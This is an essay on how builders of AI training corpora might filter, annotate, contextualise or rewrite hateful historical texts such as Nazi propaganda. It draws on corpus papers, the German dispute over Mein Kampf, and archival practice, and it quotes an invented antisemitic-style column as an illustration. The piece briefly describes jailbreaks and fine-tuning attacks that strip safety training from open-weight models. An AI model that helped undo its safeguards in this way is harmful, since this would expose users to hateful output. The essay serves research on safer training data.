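# Contextualising or removing extremist historical material in AI training data

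## Hateful historical texts in training data and what can be done with them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text. Some of that text comes from digitised copies of old books, newspapers and parliamentary records, which contain Nazi propaganda, race science, defences of slavery and segregation, and a great deal of casual contempt for various groups. The people who build the collections can leave such writing out, keep it as it stands, attach a note to it, place other sources around it, or replace it with a new text.

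Archivists and scholarly editors have long faced similar decisions about whether to contextualise or remove extremist texts, but their readers usually know who printed a pamphlet and what it led to. A model is often trained on the pamphlet's text without this information.

### How a model learns from text

A model learns from a training corpus, which software first cuts into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a sequence. The training program then computes the loss, a measure of how bad the prediction was. For a single token the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.61 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the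 numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss slightly, then moves on to more text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, credit this stage with teaching models the structure of language and giving them broad knowledge of the world.

The loss formula does not account for whether a text is true or decent, so predicting a propagandist's next word well lowers the loss just as predicting a historian's does.

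Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it is given in the same manner. Given the opening of a hostile newspaper column, it will tend to produce more of the column. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that behaves in particular ways. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes one common method, supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on carefully built sets of instructions and responses. The assistant may then decline to write a column that its base model would have continued, but post-training still starts with whatever the base model has learned from the corpus.

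### Why builders turn to old books and newspapers

Builders want more text because more text lowers the loss. Wang and colleagues give a widely used formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after training on $D$ tokens:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is a floor that extra text cannot lower. With the fitted value $\beta = 0.28$, ten times as much text cuts the last term roughly in half.

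Most training text comes from the web, much of which is under copyright. Newspapers and authors have sued AI developers for using their work, and websites increasingly forbid crawlers to copy their pages. Old printed works avoid this problem once their copyright has expired. In the United States, copyright has expired on everything published before 1931. In the European Union, it generally lasts until seventy years after the author's death, so the writings of Nazi leaders who died in 1945 entered the public domain there at the start of 2016.

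*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) presents an open collection of about two trillion tokens and argues that its historical books and periodicals add languages, periods and literary styles that are scarce in web text. The paper compared the collection with FineWeb, a large web corpus, and found that fewer than 2% of pages overlapped. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) documents 983,004 volumes from Harvard's collections, released by Harvard Law School Library's Institutional Data Initiative, which contain 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages. Some researchers train "vintage" models only on text printed up to a chosen date.

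How much hateful historical texts matter depends on who is building the model. Recent models with public documentation were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, and Harvard's million books would make up less than 2% of that. But a developer who uses only openly licensed text may depend on old print. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 154.56 billion tokens of open German text, with 47% from newspaper archives and 32% from one set of public-domain literature. A developer relying on this corpus could not drop old print without losing most of the data.

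### What the collections hold

The largest newspaper source in the German collection is an online portal with holdings from 1671 to 1994, including the Nazi years, but the collection uses only its public-domain issues. About 60% of Harvard's volumes date from 1820 to 1920, with a peak between 1880 and 1910, when European empires were near their height and race science was respectable. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn users of the books to expect racism, sexism and colonial attitudes.

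For the Polish project *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), researchers trained models only on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. When given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of the models continued it as a serialised newspaper column. The smaller model, with 107 million parameters, produced a stock figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger, with 349 million, wrote in the style of a demographic study and invented its figures, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines later, 82,000 in the whole province. Since the prompt named the topic, the test shows that the models can reproduce this discourse on request but gives little indication of how often they would do so unprompted. The researchers chose not to suppress it because they consider it evidence that the model has learned the print of its period, and they think a sanitised model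 would be less useful to historians. They do advise against offering the models to the public without a filter and a visible explanation.

Other documents are harder to classify. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) draws on newspaper adverts that describe enslaved people. Such an advert is a business notice that may contain no invective, and it may be one of the few surviving records of the person it describes.

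An invented example helps to sort these cases. In March 1932 the *Harbour Gazette*, a small-town newspaper, prints a column about an equally fictional minority, the Marrish:

> The cannery has let go two hundred men since Christmas. Whoever wants the reason may look to the Marrish families in Dock Street, who will work for any wage. While they stay, our own sons will stand idle.

This text is hateful, though mild, because the columnist wrote it to turn readers against a group. Now suppose that a judge quotes all three sentences in a ruling against the newspaper, a Marrish woman repeats them in a memoir, and a historian prints them in a chapter on the slump. Those texts contain the same words but are about hatred, and anyone who wants a model to understand persecution would want them in the corpus. The *Gazette* also carries ordinary period prejudice, such as an advert for a kitchen maid that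 ends "no Marrish". The advertiser takes the exclusion for granted, as most readers of the day would have, and is not campaigning for anything.

Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, used a similar distinction in a scale from 0 to 3 for scoring historical documents. A text that mentions a stereotype objectively scores 0, implied prejudice scores 1, openly stated prejudice scores 2, and text that promotes hatred or the superiority of one group scores 3. They had a language model apply the scale to samples from 13 historical collections, and for each kind of prejudice it generally scored fewer than 5% of texts above 0. If Harvard's books were similar, 5% of them would still be 12 billion tokens.

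### The Pile's decision and what came after

The best-known decision to exclude a historical source concerns the Pile, an English corpus that the research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020. In an appendix to *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) list the US Congressional Record, the official record of debates in Congress since 1800, among the sources they considered and rejected. They write that it reflects the opinions and biases of the political class over two centuries, including segregationism and xenophobia. They found "a large quantity of extremely racist content" in it and did not think that appropriate in a dataset for general-purpose models.

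The Pile's developers published their reason for excluding the US Congressional Record, which few developers do. But the decision was blunt, because it removed speeches against slavery and for the civil rights acts along with those on the other side. The Pile also kept US court opinions and old books from Project Gutenberg, a volunteer digital library, both of which contain some of the same prejudices.

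Builders of later collections have mostly kept such sources but differed over how to treat their contents. The Common Pile, which some of the same people assembled in 2025, contains British House of Commons debates from 1918 onward and 2.7 million US government documents. Kandpal and colleagues list congressional hearing transcripts among the government documents but do not mention the Record. They released the collection in a fairly raw state and filtered it only for the models they trained themselves. That filtering included toxicity classifiers, programs that score text for hatred, abuse or violence. They ran these on pre-1929 books and court decisions but not on the parliamentary debates, the government documents or Project Gutenberg, so a racist speech in the Commons was not screened even though a judgment quoting a racist pamphlet was.

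Langlais and colleagues screen the public-domain part of Common Corpus for toxicity because, they write, many of its older texts fall short of modern ethical standards and training on them would put harmful language back into circulation. By contrast, the Harvard group preparing a new version of the book collection says in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) that they "prefer to *mark* and *annotate* rather than rewrite or remove". Their annotations record features such as a paragraph's language and whether it duplicates another, but none identifies hatred. The group's work on its newspaper collection comes closer. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) searched 16.3 billion tokens of American newspapers from 1795 to 1930 for terms from existing word lists on race, ethnicity, immigration and citizenship,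 and recorded every match. They offer the matches as a navigational aid and caution against judging any text by them.

### Five ways to treat one column

**Removal**, or filtering, means leaving a document out of the corpus because of its content. A builder can remove the *Gazette*'s column, every issue in which the columnist appears, or the whole newspaper. The model then isn't trained to produce the column, but it also never learns that the cannery dismissed two hundred men, or that a newspaper in 1932 blamed the Marrish for it.

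**Keeping the document intact** means that the column enters training word for word. The builder may describe it in a catalogue or warn about it in the documentation, but neither the description nor the warning reaches the model unless someone adds it to the training text.

**Annotation** adds a note, warning, tag or comment and leaves the column's own words alone. A note might read:

> This opinion column ran in the *Harbour Gazette* in March 1932. The cannery cut its workforce after export orders collapsed. Marrish workers held about one job in thirty there and earned the same wage as everyone else. The town expelled its Marrish residents two years later.

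By default, training teaches the model to produce both the note and the column. A builder can use loss masking to keep chosen tokens in the model's context without training it to produce them. If the column were masked, the model would learn to write the note in response to the column but would not be trained to write the column itself.

**Surrounding the document with other sources** provides context for it. The builder might place the column between the cannery's payroll for 1932 and a letter from a Marrish resident, and follow them with the historian's chapter. These sources need to be close together because a model in training reads a limited stretch of text at a time. For the models that Kandpal and colleagues trained, the limit was 4,096 tokens, perhaps ten pages of a book. A rebuttal elsewhere in the corpus still affects the model, but the model does not read it together with the column.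 A looser approach is to change the proportions of sources in the corpus. Kandpal and colleagues used only a quarter of their Library of Congress books and repeated Wikipedia and its sister sites six times. They did this for quality, but a builder could use the same kind of weighting to include more text by historians than by propagandists.

**Rewriting** replaces the column with a new text that keeps its information and either drops or condemns its hatred. A version that drops the hatred might read, "The cannery has let go two hundred men since Christmas, and work is scarce in Dock Street." Nobody could tell from this version that the newspaper had attacked anyone. A version that condemns the hatred might read, "In March 1932 a columnist in the *Harbour Gazette* blamed the Marrish minority for two hundred dismissals at the cannery, which a fall in exports had caused."

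### Where the positions part

People who favour removal expect a model trained without such columns to be less likely to write them. This matters most for models that anyone can download because, as Arnett and colleagues point out, the developer cannot place a filter between such a model and its users. Opponents answer that the model may also fail to recognise hateful columns. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which toxicity filtering reduced toxic output but also weakened the model's ability to identify toxic text.

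Adding a warning note to a hateful historical text helps only if the model learns something from the note. People who see the warning read the text differently, but a model trained on both may simply learn to predict each one without using the note to interpret the text.

Every option except keeping everything intact also requires finding the column first. The Harvard scans run to 394 million pages. A person reading a page a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,300 years to read them, so software has to do the sorting, and it would have to distinguish the columnist from the judge who quotes him.

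Another question is who may write the context, since a local historian, a descendant of the Marrish families and an employee of an AI company would probably each annotate the *Gazette*'s column differently. In Arnett and colleagues' procedure for Common Corpus, a language model writes the warnings and the rewritten texts.

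## The case for removing the material

Leaving the *Harbour Gazette*'s column out of the corpus avoids having to decide who should annotate it, but people who favour removal also have weightier reasons. They hold that circulating such a text again injures the people it attacked, that good scholarship already supplies whatever it could teach, and that a model cannot recite a text that was not in its training data. Germans debated the first two points long before language models existed, in a dispute over *Mein Kampf*, Adolf Hitler's two-volume political tract from the mid-1920s.

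### Injury and honour

In January 2016 the Institute of Contemporary History in Munich published a critical edition of *Mein Kampf*, a scholarly edition that prints the full text with its variants, sources and commentary. In *Absolute Evil*, which first ran in a German newspaper on the eve of publication, Adler (2017) argued that the project was bound to fail. Adler's reasoning was that scholars make such editions for works they want to preserve, such as Homer or the Talmud, and can establish and explain an author's words but have no method for neutralising them. An edition of *Mein Kampf* therefore gives Hitler his say again, now with the standing of a classic. If editors steer readers against the text, they become polemicists and give up their independence as researchers, but if they don't, they cannot know whether readers will approve of what they find. Adler saw no way out of this and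 thought it a mockery to present the edition as a tribute to the dead. A year later, in *Absolute Evil Cannot be Neutralized*, Adler (2017) added that societies need taboos to keep out social dangers, including slanderous books.

Ministers in Bavaria, the state that held the copyright to *Mein Kampf*, spoke mainly of the survivors. Bausback (2014), in *Grußwort des Herrn Staatsministers Prof. Dr. Bausback beim Jahresempfang der Regionalbischöfin Breit-Keßler*, a speech by the state's justice minister, said that Germany owed it to Holocaust victims and their families to use the criminal law fully against reprints. The education minister reported in the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Der Umgang mit Hitlers Hetzschrift Mein Kampf stellt große Herausforderung dar* (2016) that, after long talks with victims and relatives, the government was certain a new edition would wound them deeply. But the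 president of the Central Council of Jews in Germany, who wanted the book to stay banned, did not object to an academic edition for research and teaching, according to a Reuters report in The Forward, *Is Hitler's 'Mein Kampf' Still Inflammatory or a Tool To Fight Hate*.

Adler's point about honour hardly applies to a training corpus, where the *Gazette*'s column is mixed in with recipes and court reports and nobody gains prestige from its inclusion. The point about injury applies more strongly, because a reprint only repeats old sentences, whereas a model trained on them can write new ones. It could produce a column about today's Marrish families, with no date or byline to show where the style came from.

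### Bavaria's copyright

Bavaria came closer than any corpus builder to testing what removal does in public. After the war the Allies transferred the rights of the Nazi party's publishing house to the state. According to Baumgärtner's (2016) handbook for teachers, *Mein Kampf in der historisch-politischen Bildung*, the state, and from 1965 its finance ministry, refused permission to publish *Mein Kampf* in any form and enforced the refusal in court. It made few exceptions. Sundermeier, in the weekly *Jungle World*, mentions a handful of annotated extracts, and the news agency JTA reported that one finance minister would accept only the Hebrew translation published by the Hebrew University.

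The policy blocked people who wanted to publish the text with commentary as well as admirers of Hitler. The Local's *Munich court stops 'Mein Kampf' reprint* (2012) reports that a court stopped Peter McGee, a British publisher, from printing extracts with commentary by historians that year. He had more success with newspapers. An Associated Press story carried by IFJ, the International Federation of Journalists, describes an earlier ruling that Bavaria's rights in two Nazi papers had expired for issues from before 1939. Bavaria also refused to let the Munich institute include *Mein Kampf* in its scholarly series of Hitler's speeches and writings.

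In April 2012 the government announced that it would publish its own annotated editions of *Mein Kampf* just before the copyright ran out, according to DW's *'Mein Kampf' to be reprinted* (2012). It dropped the plan the following year. The Forward's *German State Will Not Publish Reprint of 'Mein Kampf'* quotes a minister explaining that any reprint "would cause enormous pain" to victims and their families.

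Copyright let the state prevent any new complete edition of Mein Kampf from being lawfully published in Germany until the end of 2015, and the first to appear afterwards carried some 3,500 annotations. But copyright did not affect existing copies. Reuters put sales by 1945 at 12 million, and a critic in The Conversation called the block absurd because families had kept many of those copies and anyone could read the text free online. Libraries also kept their copies, and the journal APuZ (2015) noted that readers could buy the book second-hand. Baumgärtner points out the odd result that German readers could easily find the bare text online but could not buy a version with a historian's notes.

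It is unknown whether the policy kept anyone from Nazism. Baumgärtner cites political scientists who found the book popular among neo-Nazis but of limited use to them as a text. Gestrich and Schaich's *Preface* (2017) to a collection of articles on the edition notes that very little research exists on the question. The block may have made the book more glamorous. A book extract on the library lending site Onleihe (2020) argues that the widespread but mistaken belief that *Mein Kampf* was completely banned made it interesting. The extract describes a satirist who read passages aloud at more than 1,400 performances and won praise for breaking a taboo.

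A corpus builder has more control than Bavaria had, because a model in pretraining is trained only on what the builder includes, but the removal has to be thorough. If the builder leaves out the scanned book but keeps a large web crawl in which many pages contain the same text, the model will still be trained on it, much as readers could still find the text despite Bavaria's efforts.

### What German criminal law restricts

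Besides copyright law, Germany has criminal laws against distributing some extremist material. Section 86 of the criminal code forbids spreading propaganda for banned parties and former Nazi organisations if the content attacks the democratic constitutional order or understanding between peoples. In 1979 the Federal Court of Justice held that this did not cover the sale of old copies of *Mein Kampf*, because a book from before the Federal Republic could not have been aimed at the republic's constitution. Prosecutors can instead use section 130, on incitement to hatred. The Bavarian government considers printing the unaltered text for distribution an offence under that section.

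Section 86a covers the symbols of unconstitutional and terrorist organisations, such as flags, badges, pieces of uniform, slogans and salutes, according to *Das strafbare Verwenden von Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger und terroristischer Organisationen* (Trips-Hebert, 2021), a briefing by the German parliament's research service. The ban is meant to stop these organisations from reviving and to avoid any impression that the state tolerates them, so a prosecutor need not show that a particular display did harm. In 2021 legislators replaced the word "writings" in the section with "content" because most of this material now travels online.

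These prohibitions have a broad exception. Section 86, as reproduced by bpb, the Federal Agency for Civic Education, exempts material that serves civic education, art, science, research, teaching or reporting on history, and section 130 includes the same exception. German law thus restricts the circulation of Nazi texts but lets scholars use them. Someone who wants to keep such texts out of a general-purpose chatbot can likewise support keeping the *Gazette* in the archive and letting a historian train a research model on it.

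### Scholarship in place of the source

Adler wanted Germans to learn about Hitler from biographies such as those by Ian Kershaw and Peter Longerich. He argued that *Mein Kampf* matters only because its author became a mass murderer, so readers can understand it only together with his crimes. By the same reasoning, a developer would drop the column from a corpus and keep the historian's chapter on the slump, which reports the column and what happened to the Marrish. A developer with trillions of tokens would lose a trivial amount of text.

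Historians disagree about how far a biography can stand in for its source. History News Network's *Bavaria Vows to Keep Hitler Out of Print* quotes Edith Raim of the Munich institute, who called *Mein Kampf* one of the central texts for explaining National Socialism. Longerich himself told Reuters that in an age of mass media "texts cannot be locked away". Still, a chatbot may be able to answer a pupil's questions about Kershaw's findings without being trained on *Mein Kampf*, even though Kershaw had to read it to write about it.

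The argument is weaker for more obscure texts. In the example, the *Gazette* has a historian, but most provincial newspapers have none. A hateful column in one of them may be the only surviving account of the events it describes.

### Why post-training may not be enough

A developer could keep the column and train the finished assistant not to imitate it. Advocates of removal reply that this training is shallow. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a "wrapper" around abilities that stay in the model, where a little more training can revive them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) likewise concludes from past work that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Users also get around refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to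 defeat a model's safety training.

The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards within a few hundred steps of further training. A step is one adjustment of the parameters after a small batch of text. If the base model could write the *Gazette*'s column, someone with modest equipment could probably get it to do so again.

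### How builders filter a corpus

The crudest filter is a list of web addresses. It removes every page from a listed site, such as a known neo-Nazi forum, before any analysis of the text. Scanned books have no web address, but a developer can use catalogue records to exclude everything from the Nazi party's publishing house. Neither method would exclude the *Gazette*, an ordinary small-town newspaper.

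Word-list filters remove documents that contain certain terms. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* that these filters miss hateful pages that avoid the listed words and discard scholarly pages that use them. The *Gazette*'s column contains no slur, so a word-list filter would miss it.

With a classifier, the builder instead removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Ngo and colleagues obtained their score from a language model. They wrote short "trigger phrases" that expressed racist or jingoistic views and attached each phrase $t$ to the opening of each document $d$. The model then calculated how probable the phrase was as a continuation. They removed a document if its highest score exceeded the threshold:

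$$\max_t \log p(t \mid d) > -4.0$$

One filter removes pages after which a racist slogan seems natural, because such pages probably share the slogan's outlook. Together with a word list, it removed 3.7% of the corpus. Small models trained on the remainder produced less toxic text than models trained on everything, but did slightly worse on standard language tests. The filter also caught some writing against racism. A lower threshold would catch more propaganda, but also more innocent pages.

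Rathi and Radford filter single tokens so that a builder can keep the rest of a document. A classifier marks the unwanted tokens, and the builder then applies either loss masking, which leaves them in the model's input, or token removal, which replaces them with a blank placeholder. In the judge's ruling against the *Gazette*, a builder could blank the three quoted sentences and keep the rest. In the column itself, the builder could remove the accusation but keep the sentence about two hundred dismissals.

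Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering tokens did less damage to the neighbouring subject of biology than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. A model trained on unfiltered data needed only about one seven-thousandth of the training compute to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, and about one-thirtieth to match the document-filtered one. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, but their results in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

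Rathi and Radford also suggest that a developer could give the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. That resembles the German exception for research, with the developer deciding who qualifies.

### Ignorance that lasted

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the effect of filtering training data withstands determined attempts to undo it. They wanted models that knew little about biology relevant to weapons, and they measured this with questions on related but less dangerous science. They first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which left more than 91% of the corpus untouched. In one version, a classifier then reviewed the flagged documents from the last part of training and returned the harmless ones. A stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of pretraining documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing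 used for training.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on the dangerous topics, and they showed no clear loss elsewhere. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of the missing science, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only by post-training. Replacing the removed papers with deliberately false versions was not convincingly better than leaving them out.

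Filtering did not help when someone supplied a passage containing the answer, which the filtered models could use about as well as an ordinary model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one safeguard among several.

### From virology to ideology

These results concern technical knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues doubt that they extend to hatred. Facts about a virus are precise, and a model learns them from a small part of the corpus, whereas a tendency to write toxic text requires no precise knowledge. They hypothesise that this difference explains why other researchers found that models trained only on safe text were sometimes easier to attack. When O'Brien and colleagues tested some of those models, the filtered ones did not consistently resist further training better than the unfiltered ones.

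Rathi and Radford are more hopeful and expect their findings to extend to character traits, but part of their evidence suggests otherwise. After training to refuse medical questions, their token-removal models refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. They attribute this to the novelty of the subject, since the model only had to separate words it had learned from words it had not. As they acknowledge, toxic text lacks this novelty because its words are familiar from elsewhere. The *Gazette*'s columnist wrote about wages, families and sons. A model can learn those words from harmless pages, learn scapegoating from an attack on some other group, and combine them when prompted.

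The amount of material matters too. If 5% of the Harvard collection were prejudiced and a filter caught 95% of that, about 600 million tokens of prejudiced text would remain, equivalent to 2,400 average volumes. A model can learn a good deal from small remnants. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

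An attacker would also find it easier to restore extremist material to a model than weapons-related knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think the shortage of good training text may be the main obstacle to restoring weapons-related knowledge, and they note that the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. Nazi propaganda, by contrast, is free to download. Baumgärtner attributes the continuing force of single sentences from *Mein Kampf* to their simplicity and clear division into friend and enemy, and a model should need far fewer examples to learn that pattern than to learn virology.

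Ngo and colleagues' results suggest that filtering can make a model less likely to produce hatred in ordinary use, even if it does not make the model incapable of it. Removal should work best against recitation, since the exact wording of a pamphlet is precise knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' sense. But historians quote pamphlets, and they quote the more famous texts more often. A developer who wanted to keep all of the text of *Mein Kampf* out of the training data would also have to cut the quotations from Kershaw's biography of Hitler.

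## The case for keeping documents intact and describing them

Most archivists would strongly object to cutting quotations out of a biography to stop a model from reciting them. They treat a document as evidence of what somebody did, so they keep it as its maker left it, however vile it is. They record anything a reader ought to know about it in the catalogue, the provenance record or the terms of access.

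Missing records can benefit the perpetrators. Jo and Gebru (2020) note in *Lessons from Archives* that Gestapo officers burned papers about their organisation and its procedures at the end of the Second World War to avoid prosecution. The *Harbour Gazette*'s column is likewise more useful to the Marrish than to the columnist's heirs, because it ties an accusation to a newspaper and a date. A descendant who wants the town to admit what happened can produce it. A paraphrase would be less useful because the town could dispute it.

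### Provenance and original order

Provenance is the record of who made a document, when and why, and who has kept it since. An archive keeps each creator's papers together, separate from everyone else's and in the order the creator filed them, whereas a library shelves books by subject. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) traces these archival practices to the state archives that emerged after the French Revolution.

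Suppose the *Gazette*'s editor kept a letter from the cannery's owner clipped to the draft of the column. If an archivist refiled the letter under "fishing industry" and the draft under "minorities", nobody could see that the owner had asked for the column, even though the text of both documents was unchanged.

Desai and colleagues note that most training corpora carry little or no information about where their documents came from. *Wieszcz-XIX*, a collection of Polish print from before 1918, is an exception, since its developer published a ledger with the source of every document. According to the ledger, 78.6% of the text came through the Jagiellonian Digital Library, so a model trained on the collection largely reflects what one institution acquired and chose to scan.

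Even if every scanned document is kept intact, documents that nobody has scanned will still be missing from the training data. In *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (2026), a white paper by Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, Abigail Potter of the Library of Congress writes that major libraries have typically digitised less than 10% of their collections, and archives and museums even less.

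### What archives revise

Archivists do rewrite the titles and summaries in their catalogues. Staff wrote these, sometimes generations ago, and often shared the prejudices of their day. Under the Rhode Island State Archives' *State Archives’ Statement on Potentially Harmful Content*, staff cannot alter an original record, but they can revise earlier descriptions and acknowledge in a description that a record is harmful. The archive asks anyone who reports a passage to quote it and, if possible, suggest an alternative.

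Archivists call this work reparative description. Yale University Library wants it to produce descriptions that are accurate, inclusive and centred on the communities concerned, according to the library news site infoDOCKET. The work also makes records easier to find. The NYC Municipal Archives' *Harmful Content Remediation Project Update* explains that researchers who search with current terms may miss records that the catalogue describes in old ones. One of its captions, for a 1937 photograph of a cigar-store figure, keeps a slur for Indigenous women in quotation marks and adds a plain description in square brackets. The City Archives & Special Collections in New Orleans tries to follow the same convention throughout, with brackets for the archivist's notes and quotation marks for the creator's words. A corpus builder who adds notes to documents also needs a way to distinguish them from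 the original text.

Many archives also post a general warning. The US National Archives describes the records in its online catalogue as "the raw materials of history" and puts the same banner at the top of every page, warning users that some records are disturbing, biased or offensive. The banner is not specific to any record.

Describing individual records takes far more work, as the National Archives' scans of Nazi Party files show. They include 121 rolls of microfilm from a 1939 party census. In *Provenance Without Context*, the blogger metaarchivist explains that the catalogue describes almost everything by series and roll. Nobody transcribed the name, birth date or membership number on the membership cards, so each card is an unlabelled frame in a long PDF. A user can establish that a card comes from the party's own files but learns nothing from the catalogue about the person on it.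 Similarly, a newspaper archive that catalogues the *Gazette* only by title and date gives readers no information about the column on page four.

### Whether a note helps the people insulted

A Marrish reader who opens the March 1932 issue finds the accusation as the town read it. A notice elsewhere on the site does not soften it, and someone who arrives from a search engine may never see the notice. Revising the catalogue does not change the content either, and *Report Addressing Harmful Content 2024* (Paquet, 2024), a study of archives, lists harmful content as a separate problem from harmful language in descriptions.

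Archivists reply that changing the record would harm the Marrish reader more than leaving it intact. A softened column would spare some pain, but it would also protect the columnist and the town. Archivists can limit the injury in other ways. They can restrict who sees a record, or let the people it concerns decide. Jo and Gebru describe Mukurtu, a system in which Indigenous communities store their own material, flag what is sensitive and set the terms on which others may see and circulate it. Archivists also support community archives, in which a group collects its own papers. Desai and colleagues report that these serve partly as evidence against the harmful material in older collections. A Marrish archive of letters and wage slips could provide such evidence against the column while leaving its text unchanged.

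This is a good reply for an archive with a reading room, but a weaker one for a chatbot, because users see the model's newly composed sentences without a catalogue page. Some objections also cannot be resolved by any description. Jana Keck, a historian who contributed to Lee and colleagues' white paper, points out that the Holocaust involved turning people into lists, photographs and numbers. Keck is uneasy about feeding these traces into systems that merge them with millions of unrelated items, often without consent. Keck's essay concerns image generators and the records of victims, so it does not bear directly on propaganda. But a deportation list in a text corpus would raise the same worry, however carefully an archivist had catalogued it.

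### Corpora as archives

Jo and Gebru want machine-learning researchers to borrow archivists' procedures. They object that dataset builders collect whatever text is easy to get, which they call a "laissez-faire" approach. Their main example is the corpus behind GPT-2. OpenAI gathered about 8 million documents by following links from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes, and controlled content mainly through that threshold and a blocklist of offensive forums. Reddit's American users were disproportionately young, male and urban, and nobody had decided to train the model mainly on what interested them.

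Jo and Gebru interviewed archivists at the Hoover Archives in Stanford. The archive's mission statement sets out which subjects it covers, and a more detailed policy specifies what to collect and where to look. Staff then appraise each collection, asking how rare it is, whether its provenance is authentic and what value it will have for future generations. Finally, they go through the folders or single documents and may discard some as irrelevant or too private. Archivists also record these decisions. Jo and Gebru write that such layers of review are unheard of in machine learning.

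Archives can keep documents intact without keeping every document. They routinely turn material away, and the rule against alteration applies to what they accept. Jo and Gebru propose that, for a corpus like GPT-2's, committees with outside experts rule on politically extremist texts and on data that targets people by race or gender. Such a committee might well leave the *Gazette* out, but it would have to record the decision. Jo and Gebru concede that full-time staff and record-keeping would be expensive for very large corpora, and that selective collecting gives the selectors power. They answer that this power is spread more widely when several people review one another's choices than when a single engineer decides.

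Their own paper gives an example of how to describe a hateful document. It reproduces a December 1941 page from *LIFE* magazine that claimed to teach readers to tell Japanese from Chinese people by their features. The caption gives the date and explains that the article was meant to spite Japanese Americans after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Desai and colleagues treat training corpora as informal archives and toxicity filters as a form of appraisal, an archivist's judgement about what to keep. On this view, someone who writes a list of forbidden words is deciding whose language matters. The builders of C4, a widely used web corpus, dropped every page that contained a word from such a list. A later investigation found that the corpus still contained harmful language, and that the list had disproportionately excluded pages that mentioned sexual minorities and text in African American English.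 Archivists with colonial collections, by contrast, consult experts and members of the affected groups before they mark or annotate offensive language.

The paper does not recommend that builders include everything. It warns that releasing a corpus with unrestricted language may elevate hateful material and encourage its reuse, which is close to Adler's fear about a scholarly edition of *Mein Kampf*. At a minimum, it calls on builders to document what they excluded, how and why. The Pile's developers did part of this when they explained why they had rejected the Congressional Record.

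Part of the archival argument doesn't apply well to a training corpus. An archive that destroys its only copy of the *Gazette* destroys the evidence, but the archive still has its copy if a developer leaves the newspaper out of a corpus. Desai and colleagues point out that a web crawl may hold the last copy of a deleted page, though they don't consider corpora a substitute for proper web archives. The duty to preserve evidence therefore gives a developer little reason to train on the column.

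### Models that need the text as printed

Developers of vintage models have a more direct reason to keep old documents intact. They want a model whose vocabulary, assumptions and ignorance match those of a past period, and every modern correction weakens that match. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

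Modern models can also imitate old writing, so training on period text does not necessarily add anything. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. One part measures whether a model gives a higher probability to an answer from a period text than to wrong or anachronistic alternatives. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, talkie's base model picked the period answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a version trained on web text. On questions calling for a short passage from a particular social viewpoint, the figures were 24.9% and 13.6%.

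When Underwood and colleagues had the models write freely, however, the vintage models could not match the commercial ones. No model's portrayal of the past was fully persuasive. Training on period text seems to help a model predict what people would have written, but not yet to help it write better.

Spelling is a simpler measure. Much Polish print before 1918 used the ending *-cya* where later print has *-cja*. Scholars often modernise spelling before processing old texts, but the developer of *Wieszcz-XIX* kept the original spelling. Given neutral prompts, the largest model used the later ending 27% of the time, close to the 33% in period documents that the developer had kept out of training. The developer also asked a modern Polish model to continue a newspaper of 1905, and it used the later ending 97% of the time. When the developer put four passages in the old spelling before the prompt,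 the modern model still used the later ending 45% of the time, compared with 3% for the period model.

The developer's refusal to suppress antisemitic output rests on the same reasoning. A historian cannot learn how newspapers wrote about Jews in 1900 from a model trained without the hostile articles. The argument is persuasive for this kind of research, but it does not support including the same articles in the training data of a general-purpose assistant, whose users mostly want something else.

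### How often the prejudice comes out

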